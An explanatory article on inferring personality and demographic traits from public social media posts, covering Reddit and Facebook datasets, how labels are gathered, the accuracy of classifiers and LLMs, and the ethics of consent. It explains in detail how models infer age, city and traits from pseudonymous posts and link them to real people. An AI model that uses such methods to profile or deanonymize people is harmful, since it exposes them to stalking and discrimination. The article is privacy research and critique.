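# Inferring psychological traits and demographics from public online posts without consent: privacy and ethics

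## What is inferred, from what, and about whom

Attribute inference means working out facts that people have not stated about themselves, such as their age, home city, health, politics or temperament, from what they have written or done. Computer scientists have practised it on text since the 2000s under the name author profiling, and by 2013 research teams were guessing writers' age and gender in a yearly competition called PAN. The inferences are mostly drawn from public posts, which anyone, or any registered user of a site, can read without the author's approval. Researchers, companies and governments collect these posts, usually without asking the writers. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about the author of a post, have lately made attribute inference cheap enough for a private person to do.

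Reddit is a discussion site divided into topic communities (subreddits), where most people write under a made-up username. A hypothetical user, slowkettle, has never given her age, her city or any description of her character. Over a year she leaves three comments. In a thread about commuting, she writes that she fell asleep on the subway and woke up back where she started, because it only goes round in a circle. In a thread about school, she mentions that her year sat the last Standard Grades. In a thread about holidays, she says that twelve friends are sharing a house at New Year, and that she has already claimed the bedroom furthest from the kitchen and packed three books.

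A stranger can infer quite a lot from these comments. Few cities have a subway that consists of a single loop, and Glasgow is the best known of them, so it is a reasonable first guess. Standard Grades were Scottish school exams that pupils took at about 15 or 16 and that ended in 2013, so slowkettle is probably 28 or 29. A Scottish schooling also makes Glasgow far likelier than any other city with a circular line. The holiday comment fits someone quiet who plans ahead, but a sociable person with a cold coming on might have written the same. Guesses about temperament are usually less reliable. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws on Reddit, found that demographic signals in language are far more pronounced than personality signals.

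*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complains about an intersection where he always waits for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Reddit user who revealed something about his height by worrying about whether he would fit comfortably into a Miata, a small sports car.

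Revealing facts are only part of the evidence. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers that capture wording and meaning, then trained simple classifiers to guess whether the writer was female, American, under 25 or of a given personality type. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most common group. Comments in subreddits about feminism did not strongly predict gender, while comments in some subreddits with no obvious link to a trait predicted it well. Agarwalla and Sayer suspect that tone and habits of reasoning carry some of the signal. Slowkettle would probably find these harder to change than to leave out the subway and the exams.

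### Stating, inferring, recording, identifying

Arguments about cases like hers often fail to distinguish four acts. Disclosure is stating a trait, as slowkettle would have done had she written that she is 29. Inference is working a trait out from other information, as the stranger does in getting her age from an exam. Recording is writing the result down beside the username, say in a spreadsheet row that reads "slowkettle, 29, Glasgow, introverted". Identification is linking the username to a legal name.

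Inferring a trait, recording it and identifying the person can each happen without the others. A reader who guesses that a poster lives in Glasgow and scrolls on has made an inference without recording it. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PANDORA, a dataset of Reddit comments that records personality types and ages users had themselves announced, so the labels involved little inference. Some people identify themselves. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) needed accounts whose owners they could check, and found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn page in their profile.

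The usual defences each cover only some of these acts. The defence that slowkettle posted in public applies to her comments but not to her age, which she never posted. A researcher who points out that a dataset contains no names has addressed identification but not recording. Experiments can also blur the line between inference and disclosure. Agarwalla and Sayer attribute the strong results in finance communities partly to users who say outright that they are, for instance, single and male, and a classifier that picks up such a remark has found a disclosure.

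In *Social Media Data*, Singh, Polyzou and colleagues sort the attributes of each platform's users into three sets: *G*, which users supply and which has a public part and a hidden part; *B*, which the platform generates itself, such as a follower count; and *L*, which someone infers. A function *f* infers *L* from *G* and from what other platforms share about the users. Privacy settings move items from the public part of *G* to the hidden part, but *f* uses both parts, so a birthdate that a user hides from everyone else can still help the company guess her politics.

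Inferred attributes can also help identify the person behind an account. Lermen and colleagues describe unmasking an account as building a profile from its posts and then matching that profile to a known person. Du and colleagues sort inferred attributes by the harm they can do. Some, such as gender and occupation, help an outsider link an account to a person. Others, such as health conditions and relationships, rarely identify anyone but are what people least want strangers to know. Slowkettle's age and city are linking attributes. Her temperament wouldn't help anyone find her, but she might mind an employer reading about it.

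### The traits

The standard psychological model of personality is the Big Five. It came from a mid-twentieth-century effort to organise the thousands of words that languages have for character, and it is based on the observation that ratings on those words are correlated. For example, people rated as anxious also tend to be rated as fearful. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) summarise the five traits in *Personality Genomics*. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion; agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust; conscientiousness covers organisation, productivity and responsibility; neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility; and openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and a feeling for art.

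Each trait is a continuum, and psychologists usually place people on it with a self-report questionnaire. Traits divide into narrower facets, and facets into still narrower "nuances", such as enjoying poetry or leaving one's room messy. Slowkettle's early packing is evidence about a nuance, so judging her conscientiousness from it takes a further, less certain inference. Gjurković gives this as one reason why predictions of the broad traits are weak. Schwaba and colleagues add that the model is useful but not universal, since other languages yield other structures and some traits, such as humour, fall outside it.

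The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is better known to the public. It classifies people as introverted or extraverted, sensing or intuitive, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving, which gives 16 types with names like INTJ. Most personality psychologists regard the test as poorly validated, largely because it splits continuous traits into two categories. If slowkettle is near the middle on sociability, she may test as introverted in March and extraverted in April without having changed. Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui (2026), in *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, cite research in which only 47% of people got the same result on all four dichotomies after five weeks.

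Some evidence supports the test. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, drew on 193 studies with 57,170 participants and found that the questions within each scale agree well with one another, with an internal consistency between 0.845 and 0.921, where 1 is perfect. Results also matched those of six other personality instruments. But none of these studies tested the same people twice, so the review can't answer the complaint about shifting types.

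Researchers who work with posts use MBTI mainly because the labels are easy to find. Many Reddit users display their type in a short tag beside their username, and the PANDORA dataset has MBTI types for 9,084 people but Big Five scores for only 1,608. Among the 393 people with both, the two models overlapped a good deal. MBTI introversion correlated negatively with extraversion (about −0.75), perceiving with conscientiousness (−0.58) and thinking with agreeableness (−0.55), while intuition correlated positively with openness (0.43). Neuroticism had no close MBTI counterpart. Its strongest correlation was with thinking (−0.34), so an MBTI label leaves out most of what the Big Five measures about a person's proneness to distress.

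The demographic traits in PANDORA are age, gender and location. Staab and colleagues used eight attributes modelled on American census data: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. An LLM does not need a fixed list. When Du and colleagues had their system search Reddit users' histories for any personal information, it returned an average of 86 attributes per user.

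Most people in such datasets write a great deal. PANDORA holds 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users, about 1,700 each. Its users with Big Five scores are more open and less extraverted than the average test-taker, and Gjurković and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent Reddit, let alone the general population. Staying silent does not fully protect people. Singh and colleagues cite a study reporting that the accounts of eight or nine friends are enough to profile someone.

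### Degrees of identifiability and of publicness

Data about slowkettle can identify her to different degrees. If she posted under her own name, every reader would know who the comments were about. Instead, she has a pseudonymous account, with a stable username that links her comments without giving her name. A researcher might replace the username with a number, such as "author 4117". A published average, such as the mean extraversion score of all Glasgow users in a dataset, combines her score with those of many others.

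In *Shades of Gray*, Polonetsky, Tene and Finch (2016) describe a longer scale of this kind, from explicitly personal data through key-coded and pseudonymous data to anonymous totals. They argue that legal rules should vary along this scale instead of depending only on whether data are personal. They also show how loosely these terms are used. The New York Times website's privacy policy at the time listed device IDs, reading history and even location as "non-personal".

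*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, offers a more practical test. The test is whether someone could single out the same person across records and link records about that person. By that standard, the label "author 4117" does little to protect a person's identity, because it still groups all her comments together. If the file also keeps their exact wording, anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find her account, unless she has deleted the post. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya's *Privacy in Public?* makes this point about quotation in research.

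Public posts also differ in how public they are. Some are on the open web, where search engines find them. Others are visible only after a login, which may be free to anyone. Still others are in communities that anyone may enter but whose few hundred regulars know one another by username. If slowkettle described panic attacks in a support group of that size, the post would technically be public, but she would be writing for those few hundred people.

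Users also don't always choose to make their accounts public. In 2020, Singh and colleagues found that five of six large platforms, all but Snapchat, made new accounts public by default, and that most users never change the setting. Posts that were public when collected can also become unavailable online while remaining in a researcher's copy. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya rechecked samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 American election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, some 20% came from accounts that Twitter had since suspended, and the rest came from accounts that were now protected or deactivated.

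Lawyers use the term practical obscurity for the protection people have when information about them is public but hard to find and put together. In *Position*, a paper on privacy and LLMs, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) show how this protection can weaken. They asked ChatGPT's "deep research" tool, which searches the web at length and writes up what it finds, for the name of a person's pet cat, and it found the name in a comment in the code of a web page. They class this as aggregation rather than inference, because the name was already written there. The name had been safe because nobody would have looked for it there, and pet names are often the answers to password-recovery questions.

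### Who does it, and in what order

Academic researchers want such data to study how language varies with personality and age, or to find out whether language software makes more mistakes about some people than others. Platforms and advertisers want to predict what people will buy. A 2018 Pew survey that Singh and colleagues cite found that 74% of Facebook users did not know the company kept a list of their traits and interests for advertising. Data brokers, which buy, combine and sell personal records, have a similar commercial interest, while government agencies collect public posts for other purposes. Data can pass between these groups. For example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data through an academic who said he was collecting it for research.

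Private individuals can now profile people from their posts. This once took skill and many hours, which in practice limited it to targets somebody thought worth the effort. Du and colleagues assume an attacker who has an off-the-shelf LLM and no training in profiling, and they estimate that their system works more than 120 times faster than a human profiler at a fiftieth of the cost. A jealous former partner can now profile slowkettle, which would previously have taken an investigator.

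The full practice has six stages. Someone writes posts. A researcher labels some accounts, where a label is the trait value that a dataset gives for an account. A model trained on those labels, or an LLM that reads the posts directly, infers other people's traits. Someone identifies the person behind the account, someone uses the profile, and someone releases the data, as researchers did in 2016 with nearly 70,000 profiles from the dating site OkCupid.

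Few projects go through every stage. The PANDORA researchers labelled accounts and shared the data without trying to identify anyone. An attacker using an LLM can skip the labelling because the model needs no labelled examples, but researchers still need labels to measure its accuracy.

One question at every stage is whether the inference itself is wrong, or only what somebody does with it. People form impressions of one another all the time, as Gjurković remarks, and a fellow commuter who guessed slowkettle's age from her talk of exams would have done nothing objectionable. But Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya doubt that someone who accepts that each of her posts is public has also accepted what can be inferred from them together.

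The other question is whether publishing the data changes the answer. A stranger's guess fades from memory, but a row in a downloadable file remains available to every later reader, including those with better tools and worse motives. Gjurković and colleagues made PANDORA available to the research community, whereas Staab and colleagues withheld the 520 real Reddit profiles they had labelled by hand and released 525 synthetic examples instead.

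## How personality and demographic labels are attached to accounts

Training a system to infer traits from posts, or testing its guesses, requires accounts already labelled with traits such as "introverted, female, 27". These labels can come from the user's own statements, a questionnaire the user filled in, an annotator who read the user's posts, or another program's predictions. Most datasets mix these sources, sometimes for a single account. The sources differ in how much the user knew about the labelling and in how the labels can be wrong.

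### Users' own statements

Reddit users can display their MBTI type in a flair, a tag that appears only in the subreddit where they set it. Gjurković and Šnajder (2018) noticed that flairs also contain ages, genders, marital status, medical diagnoses ("Aspie", for Asperger's syndrome) and the personality types of users' partners, who may never have shared anything on Reddit themselves.

Two researchers from the University of Zagreb used flairs to build a dataset called MBTI9k. They listed every user with a type such as INTJ anywhere in a flair, then used text patterns to separate real declarations from accidental matches. For example, "KentJude" contains the letters ENTJ by chance, while "to Infjnity and Beyond" is a real declaration of INFJ. They checked unclear cases by hand and dropped those they could not resolve, such as "XNFJ", from someone undecided between introversion and extraversion.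 They also dropped anyone whose flairs gave different types. This left only 16 ESFJs and 23 ESTJs, so for the rare types they searched comments for phrases like "I am an ESFJ" and read the results.

Finally, they collected about 22.9 million comments that 13,631 of these users had written between January 2015 and November 2017. MBTI9k covers the 9,111 users who had written more than 1,000 words. The researchers removed its comments from 122 subreddits about MBTI and replaced mentions of types with placeholders, because a program could otherwise have found the labels in the text. Throughout, they preferred precision (the share of labels that are right) to recall (the share of true cases found).

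Verhoeven, Daelemans and Plank (2016), in *Creating TwiSty*, labelled Twitter accounts in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish with the MBTI types that users had tweeted about themselves. They followed an earlier project on English tweets, whose paper was subtitled "How to Get 1,500 Personality Tests in a Week". They searched for each MBTI type together with a common word of the language, such as "ich" in German, and then checked whether each tweet gave its author's type. In all six languages, "infp" was often a misspelling of "info". In Spanish, "estp" was often a misspelling of "esto", and only 313 of the 2,154 hits for that type remained after the clean-up. Across the six languages, 46,304 candidate tweets yielded 18,168 authors, partly because some people had tweeted their type more than once.

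A user who sets a flair knows that other members of that subreddit will see it, but not that a researcher will copy it into a file and attach it to everything else she has written. The label can also be wrong. Gjurković notes that many people who announce an MBTI type have never taken the official test. They may have used a free online quiz, or read descriptions of the types and picked one.

Researchers have also taken diagnoses from users' statements. Gjurković and colleagues cite Reddit studies of mental health, including SMHD (Self-reported Mental Health Diagnoses), a 2018 corpus by Arman Cohan and others. A flair that reads "Aspie" may reflect a clinician's assessment, self-diagnosis or a joke, and researchers can't tell which from the word alone. A wrong INTJ label is a nuisance to the researcher, but a psychiatric label could hurt the user if anyone traced the account, and a correct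 one could hurt more than a wrong one.

### PANDORA, step by step

PANDORA has MBTI types for 9,084 of its users, taken from the Zagreb group's earlier work and based mostly on flairs. The team also labelled 793 of them by hand for the Enneagram, a popular system with nine types.

The Big Five scores were harder to get because people rarely put five numbers in a flair. They usually paste them into a comment under a post that links to an online test. The team therefore searched for comments that mentioned agreeableness, openness and extraversion, the three trait names that users were most likely to spell correctly. They used the post each comment answered to identify the test the user had taken. They then extracted the scores with text patterns written for each test and checked every result by hand. The patterns were right for about 80% of the reports, and the team extracted the rest manually.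 This gave them scores for just over 1,000 people, from 12 tests.

Other users had pasted their scores under posts without linking to the test, so the team trained a classifier to recognise the test from the wording and layout of the report. On reports held back from training, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.4%. It added about 600 people, bringing the total with Big Five scores to 1,608. Because the classifier predicted the test for more than a third of these users, the team probably interpreted some of their scores on the wrong scale.

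Personality test sites report results on different scales. Some give raw scores and others give percentiles, which may compare a person with everyone who took the test or only with students of the same age and gender. Some users describe their results in words such as "rock-bottom". Gjurković's team converted everything to a scale from 0 to 100, so that "low" became 10–20 and "average" became 40–60. After conversion, the 155 users who reported in words average 50.1 on agreeableness, while the 365 who reported percentiles average 42.4. The two groups may differ in agreeableness, but some of the gap could come from the conversion.

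For age, gender and place, the researchers collected and read every distinct flair their users had written. They also searched comments for statements like "I'm 18 years old". When a user's flairs gave several ages, the researchers kept the latest. They found a gender for 3,084 users, an age for 2,324 and a country for 2,146. Each user has only one age label for years of comments, so a comment someone wrote at 22 may be labeled 25.

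Finally, the team collected the comments that the labelled users had posted in any subreddit since 2015. The dataset has 17,640,062 comments by 10,288 people.

A hypothetical user, mossyledger, sets her flair to INTJ in a subreddit for INTJs in 2016. Two years later, someone in a psychology subreddit links to a Big Five test, and she posts her scores, including a high one for neuroticism. In a running subreddit, where people compare times by age and gender, her flair is "F27". In a subreddit about her city, it is her neighbourhood. She has also written hundreds of comments about her job, her sister and a bad winter.

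Mossyledger volunteered each of these facts to people who had some reason to want it. The runners never learned her neuroticism score, though a curious one could have clicked on her username and searched through hundreds of comments to find it. The researchers did that work and combined the facts into a single row that she never wrote. Only 430 people in PANDORA have a row this complete, with gender, age and Big Five scores together.

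### What the PANDORA researchers said about ethics

Gjurković and colleagues did not ask individual users for consent. They rely on the ethics code for psychological research, which they say allows archival research without each participant's informed consent under certain conditions. Researchers must keep the data confidential, and disclosure of the responses must not put anyone at risk of prosecution, a lawsuit, financial loss, or damage to their job prospects or reputation.

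They also cite Reddit's User Agreement. Under it, they write, users consent to their comments being public and available to other services through Reddit's API, the interface that lets programs fetch data. Users also agree not to disclose sensitive information about other users. Anyone may ask for their content to be removed. The team had already removed content on request, and promised to treat future requests the same way and pass them on to Reddit. An academic ethics board had approved the study.

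The removal promise mainly helps people who have heard of PANDORA, and none of the steps above involved telling users about it. The argument from the User Agreement covers mossyledger's comments, which Reddit was already publishing. It applies less well to the row that puts her neuroticism score next to her neighbourhood, since the researchers made that row themselves. The condition about reputation and employability is the hardest to assess, because it depends on whether anyone could work out who she is.

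### Questionnaires

People can also supply labels on purpose. In 2007, David Stillwell, then a student, wrote a Facebook app called myPersonality that let people take psychological tests and see their results. It spread from his friends to theirs, and six million people had taken a questionnaire by the time it closed in 2012. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) write on the *myPersonality Project website* that users who wanted to donate their Facebook data had to agree to a consent statement and then confirm their choice in a window shown by Facebook. The app never recorded data about users' friends. Stillwell and Kosinski report that about 40% of users donated their data, while Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*, report about 30%, or over two million people.

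These labels are better than flairs in some ways. Everyone took a test whose questions the researchers knew, and some tests had as many as 300 questions. Users could also invite friends to rate them, which gave the researchers a second opinion. People can still flatter or misjudge themselves in a questionnaire, but Kosinski and colleagues expect better data from users who want to learn about their own personality than from those who only want to be paid, because they have less reason to lie.

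The app's users knew much more than PANDORA's did, though perhaps not everything. An article about this research from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) warned that people who click "I agree" may not realise how much they are sharing. Someone may be happy to reveal her politics without noticing that one of her photos reveals something about her health. Gizmodo found that the consent forms told users they could remove their data by no longer using the app. This became impossible once the app had closed and the researchers had anonymised the data.

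For *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to read distressing news articles and discuss them in pairs. The workers first gave their age, gender, income, education and ethnicity and took a ten-question Big Five personality test. The researchers told them that they would use the answers for research and release them in a public research dataset without identifying details. They then removed worker IDs, internet addresses and times, and read all 500 conversations to check that no identifying detail remained.

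Only 75 people took part, and one was in 88 conversations. Ten questions also give a rather rough measure of five traits. The workers were writing for researchers, and Omitaomu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the workers' reactions to the articles were natural or made up.

One argument for collecting posts without consent is that asking first might spoil the data, if people behave differently when they know that researchers are reading. Gjurković and Šnajder chose Reddit partly because people who post under their real names are more reluctant to show their personality. myPersonality largely avoided the problem of people changing their behaviour, because its users donated posts they had already written. Kosinski and colleagues list the ability to record past behaviour with consent as one of the method's advantages. Asking does exclude everyone who refuses, which in myPersonality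 was more than half of users, and it takes more work than downloading an archive, but these drawbacks are much less serious than ruined data.

### Labels that other people or programs supply

Sometimes an annotator assigns a trait that the user has neither stated nor answered a question about. In TwiSty, the MBTI type comes from the user's own tweet, but Verhoeven and colleagues inferred gender from the user's name or handle and, if that failed, from the profile picture and description. They recorded only M or F and left out anyone they could not classify. The user knows nothing about this and may never have intended to state a gender.

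Gender is fairly easy to judge from a name, but psychological judgements are harder. In Empathic Conversations, workers rated each message for empathy, emotion and how much the writer revealed about themselves. Their agreement on empathy was only 0.274 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The conversation partners also rated each other's empathy, and these ratings correlated with the rated person's own report at only 0.125 for whoever had started the conversation and 0.35 for the other. Empathy towards a news story is a passing state rather than a trait, so raters might do better with extraversion. Still, Gjurković rightly separates predicting how people describe themselves from predicting how others see them, since the two are easy to confuse. A system trained on annotators' labels learns to predict how others see a person.

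Programs can also label accounts, and much faster. To study bias, the PANDORA team trained a gender classifier on comments by 24,954 Reddit users outside PANDORA. They had labelled these users automatically by looking for "/f/" or "/m/" in their flairs, a method that was 98.5% accurate when tested on PANDORA. From comments alone, the classifier correctly predicted the gender of 89.3% of 3,084 PANDORA users.

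The classifier's mistakes varied with gender and personality. It misclassified 14.4% of the women but only 8.1% of the men. Among the women it took for men, 64% were thinking types in MBTI terms, compared with 47% of the women it classified correctly. Among the men it took for women, 29% were thinking types, compared with 61% of the other men. A researcher who used these predictions as labels to test whether women on Reddit write more emotionally than men would therefore put many of the less typical women and men in the wrong group and overestimate the difference.

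The same team discarded personality results that some Reddit users had posted from Apply Magic Sauce or IBM's Watson Personality, services that guess a person's personality from their writing. Such a result may look much like a test score to the user, but a system trained on it would learn to copy another system's guesses, including its mistakes.

Predicted labels also weaken the consent behind the volunteered ones, because a volunteer decides only about her own profile, while her answers also help to profile people who would have refused. Millions of people agreed to give myPersonality their data, which researchers could use to train programs that predict traits from Facebook Likes. Such a program works on anyone whose Likes it can read. Stillwell and Kosinski quote their own 2013 warning that companies, governments or Facebook friends could apply it to large numbers of people without their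 consent and without their noticing.

### Five datasets compared

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Source of labels | Consent | Usernames and identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDORA | 10,288 users, 17.6 million comments | MBTI, Enneagram, Big Five, age, gender, place | Flairs and comments | Not asked; ethics board approval; removal on request | Reddit accounts, mostly pseudonymous from the start |
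| MBTI9k | 9,111 users | MBTI | Flairs, some comments | Not asked | Reddit accounts, mostly pseudonymous from the start |
| myPersonality | 6 million test-takers; 30–40% donated profiles | Scores on up to 25 tests, Facebook profile data | Questionnaires | Opt-in, confirmed twice | Names and Facebook IDs replaced with new codes |
| TwiSty | 18,168 authors, 34 million tweets | MBTI, gender | Own tweets for MBTI, annotators for gender | Not asked | Twitter user IDs published |
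| Empathic Conversations | 75 workers, 500 conversations | Big Five, age, gender, income, education, ethnicity | Questionnaire | Told of research use and outside release | Worker IDs, internet addresses and times removed |

Reddit users are only pseudonymous, although the Zagreb researchers describe them as anonymous. TwiSty's files list each author's Twitter ID, MBTI type and gender, along with the ID numbers of the tweets. Anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from Twitter, so deleted tweets can't be retrieved this way. But the Twitter ID identifies the account, and the MBTI type stays in the file even if the author deletes the tweet that announced it.

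### Who gets a label

The people in these datasets are not typical, largely because of how researchers found them. To be included in MBTI9k, a person had to visit a subreddit devoted to MBTI and choose to display a type in their flair. About 25% of MBTI9k users are INTPs, compared with an estimated 3.3% of Americans. ESFJs make up 0.4% of the dataset and 12.3% of Americans. Intuitive types, who like abstract ideas, make up 87% of MBTI9k and 27% of the population.

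TwiSty shows how much the makeup of a dataset depends on how and when it was collected. In it, 71% of the German authors are introverts, compared with 38% of the Dutch authors. The gap is probably mostly due to different sorts of people in the two countries taking the test and tweeting about it, rather than to a difference between Germans and Dutch people in general. MyPersonality spread from friend to friend, so its first users influenced who joined later, and people with many friends were more likely to be invited. Its size helps somewhat. People over 55 were underrepresented, but there were still nearly 100,000 of them, enough for a researcher to give them more weight.

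A biased sample can show that language and personality are related, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common a trait is or for assuming that a system will work as well on people unlike those in the sample. This matters because anybody can run the finished system on users who have never set a flair or taken a personality test.

The instability of MBTI types near the middle of a scale makes this worse. Gjurković argues that this is less of a problem on Reddit, because people who display a type tend to have more pronounced traits, and most had taken several tests and got the same result each time. That is plausible, and the researchers strengthened the effect by removing people who wrote "XNFJ" or whose flairs disagreed. But this also leaves out many of the people who are hardest to classify. A system trained on the dataset therefore has few examples of writing by people near the middle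 of a scale, though many ordinary accounts belong to such people.

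## How accurately traits can be inferred from posts

Researchers can check a guess about an account's owner if the owner has disclosed the trait being guessed. Mossyledger, for example, has posted her Big Five scores and shown her age in a flair, so a researcher can use her comments to teach a program how an anxious 27-year-old tends to write. The researcher can also hide these labels, have a program guess them from her comments, and compare the guesses with the labels.

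### The two methods

In the older method, a statistical model learns from labelled accounts which words go with a trait. The researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each word, and fills each cell with the number of times that person used that word. Some studies replaced the words with Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users endorse a page. The model then finds a weight for each column, so that a person's weighted counts add up to a number as close as possible to their label:

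predicted trait = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is how often the person used the first word, *w*₁ is the weight of that word, and *w*₀ is a constant. If people with high neuroticism scores write "exhausted" more often than others, "exhausted" gets a positive weight for neuroticism, even if nobody knows why the two go together.

In the newer method, someone gives an LLM a person's posts and asks it to infer the person's traits. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as an opening instruction, the person's posts, and a closing instruction about the answer, joined in that order. Researchers call this zero-shot because the LLM is given no examples of labelled people. Researchers can also combine the two methods by training an existing LLM further on labelled people, which is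 called fine-tuning.

For a trait with categories, such as gender or home city, researchers usually report accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. For a trait on a scale, such as extraversion, they report the correlation, *r*, between the predicted scores and the scores from a questionnaire, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. They test a trained model on people it did not learn from, so that it can't do well by memorising. The questionnaire records how people describe themselves, so if someone's answers are too flattering, a more accurate prediction counts as an error.

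### Results up to 2023

In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted traits from the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers from myPersonality. They reduced thousands of different Likes to 100 broader patterns and trained a model on those. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. It did so 85% of the time for a Democrat and a Republican, and 93% for a man and a woman. Predicted age correlated with real age at 0.75. The model's personality predictions were less accurate, with correlations from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness.

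Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait had an obvious connection to it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had Liked explicitly gay pages, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was Liking a page about curly fries.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a model that predicted personality from Facebook Likes with people who knew the user. The 86,220 volunteers had taken a 100-question personality test, and some of their Facebook friends had rated them on a ten-question version. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. The model needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and about 300 to do better than a spouse. The comparison somewhat favoured the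 model, because the researchers had trained it to predict scores on that test, while the friends had ten questions and no practice.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer personality without training either model on labelled data. They gave the models the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 adult myPersonality users, in batches of 20, and asked only for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. They ran every batch three times and averaged the results. The ratings correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, or 0.31 for GPT-4 alone. Models that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts did slightly better, averaging 0.37. Most of the correlations came close to their maximum well before the 200th update.

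Staab and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could infer demographic traits from 520 hand-labelled Reddit profiles. Its first guess was right 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95% of the time. They estimated that it was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human labellers. But the correct answers came from people who had read the profiles, so the test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about traits they could find evidence for. It would do worse on Reddit users whose posts reveal little about them.

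### Demographics on later models

For *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) took 208 PANDORA users whose flairs had consistently given the same age and sex, and deleted the comments they could detect stating either one outright, which left 93,591 comments. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, turns each comment into notes about people, places and jobs and the links between them, then answers questions about the user from those notes. It identified sex correctly for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%. Pasting a user's whole history into GPT-4o worked better. For the 143 users whom every system in the comparison could process, 94.8% of answers were correct with pasting and 85.3% with the notes. A stranger without special software can therefore infer these traits at least as accurately, unless the history is too long to paste.

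The age scoring was generous, because a guessed range counted as correct if it contained the true age. Scoring rules like this can matter more than the choice of model. Khan and colleagues also tried the pasting method on SynthPAI, a collection of invented profiles with eight labelled traits, and GPT-4o got 88.7% right. It got 70.6% when Yan and colleagues ran it on SynthPAI. Khan and colleagues had used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted the right country when the label was a city.

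Yan and colleagues also tested Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.5%, slightly below GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small free model from 2023 that runs on a good home computer, got 84% of birthplaces and 79% of genders right, but only 36% of ages and 16% of education levels. Narrow categories are generally harder to infer. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four LLMs 50 tweets per person and asked for the person's occupation, and GPT-4o did noticeably worse with detailed occupational categories than with broad ones.

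Accuracy on gender has improved only a little since 2013. Ranking a man and a woman correctly 93% of the time corresponds to classifying about 85% of people correctly, and the PANDORA team's trained classifier reached 89% before LLMs were in wide use. The larger change is that one LLM can now infer almost any trait from almost any text for very little money. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an LLM agent that searches the web for a named person and produces a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3. Over 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct. The agent starts with a name and an employer or university, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well LLMs can infer traits from pseudonymous posts, but the cost of reading and reasoning is similar.

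These tests may understate what is possible now, since much stronger models than GPT-4o were available by the time the 2026 papers appeared. It is hard to guess by how much, because an invented profile contains a limited number of clues, which limits what even a better model could infer.

### Personality on later models

Newer models have so far not clearly improved personality inference from public posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) recruited 1,214 Italian Facebook users, who consented to share two years of posts and answered a ten-question Big Five test. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each year of posts ten times. The average of all these scores correlated weakly with the test results, from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

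Their abstract gives higher figures, from 0.18 to 0.31, because they corrected for the unreliability of the short test by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For openness, the observed correlation was 0.20 and the reliability 0.42, so the corrected value is 0.20 / √0.42, or about 0.31. The corrected value estimates how well the predictions would match a perfectly reliable test. It may be too high, since the two questions on each trait cover different sides of it and would disagree somewhat even if people answered them reliably.

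The two LLMs agreed with each other far more (0.58 to 0.83) than either agreed with the users. Getting the same answer about a person from two chatbots is therefore little evidence that the answer is right.

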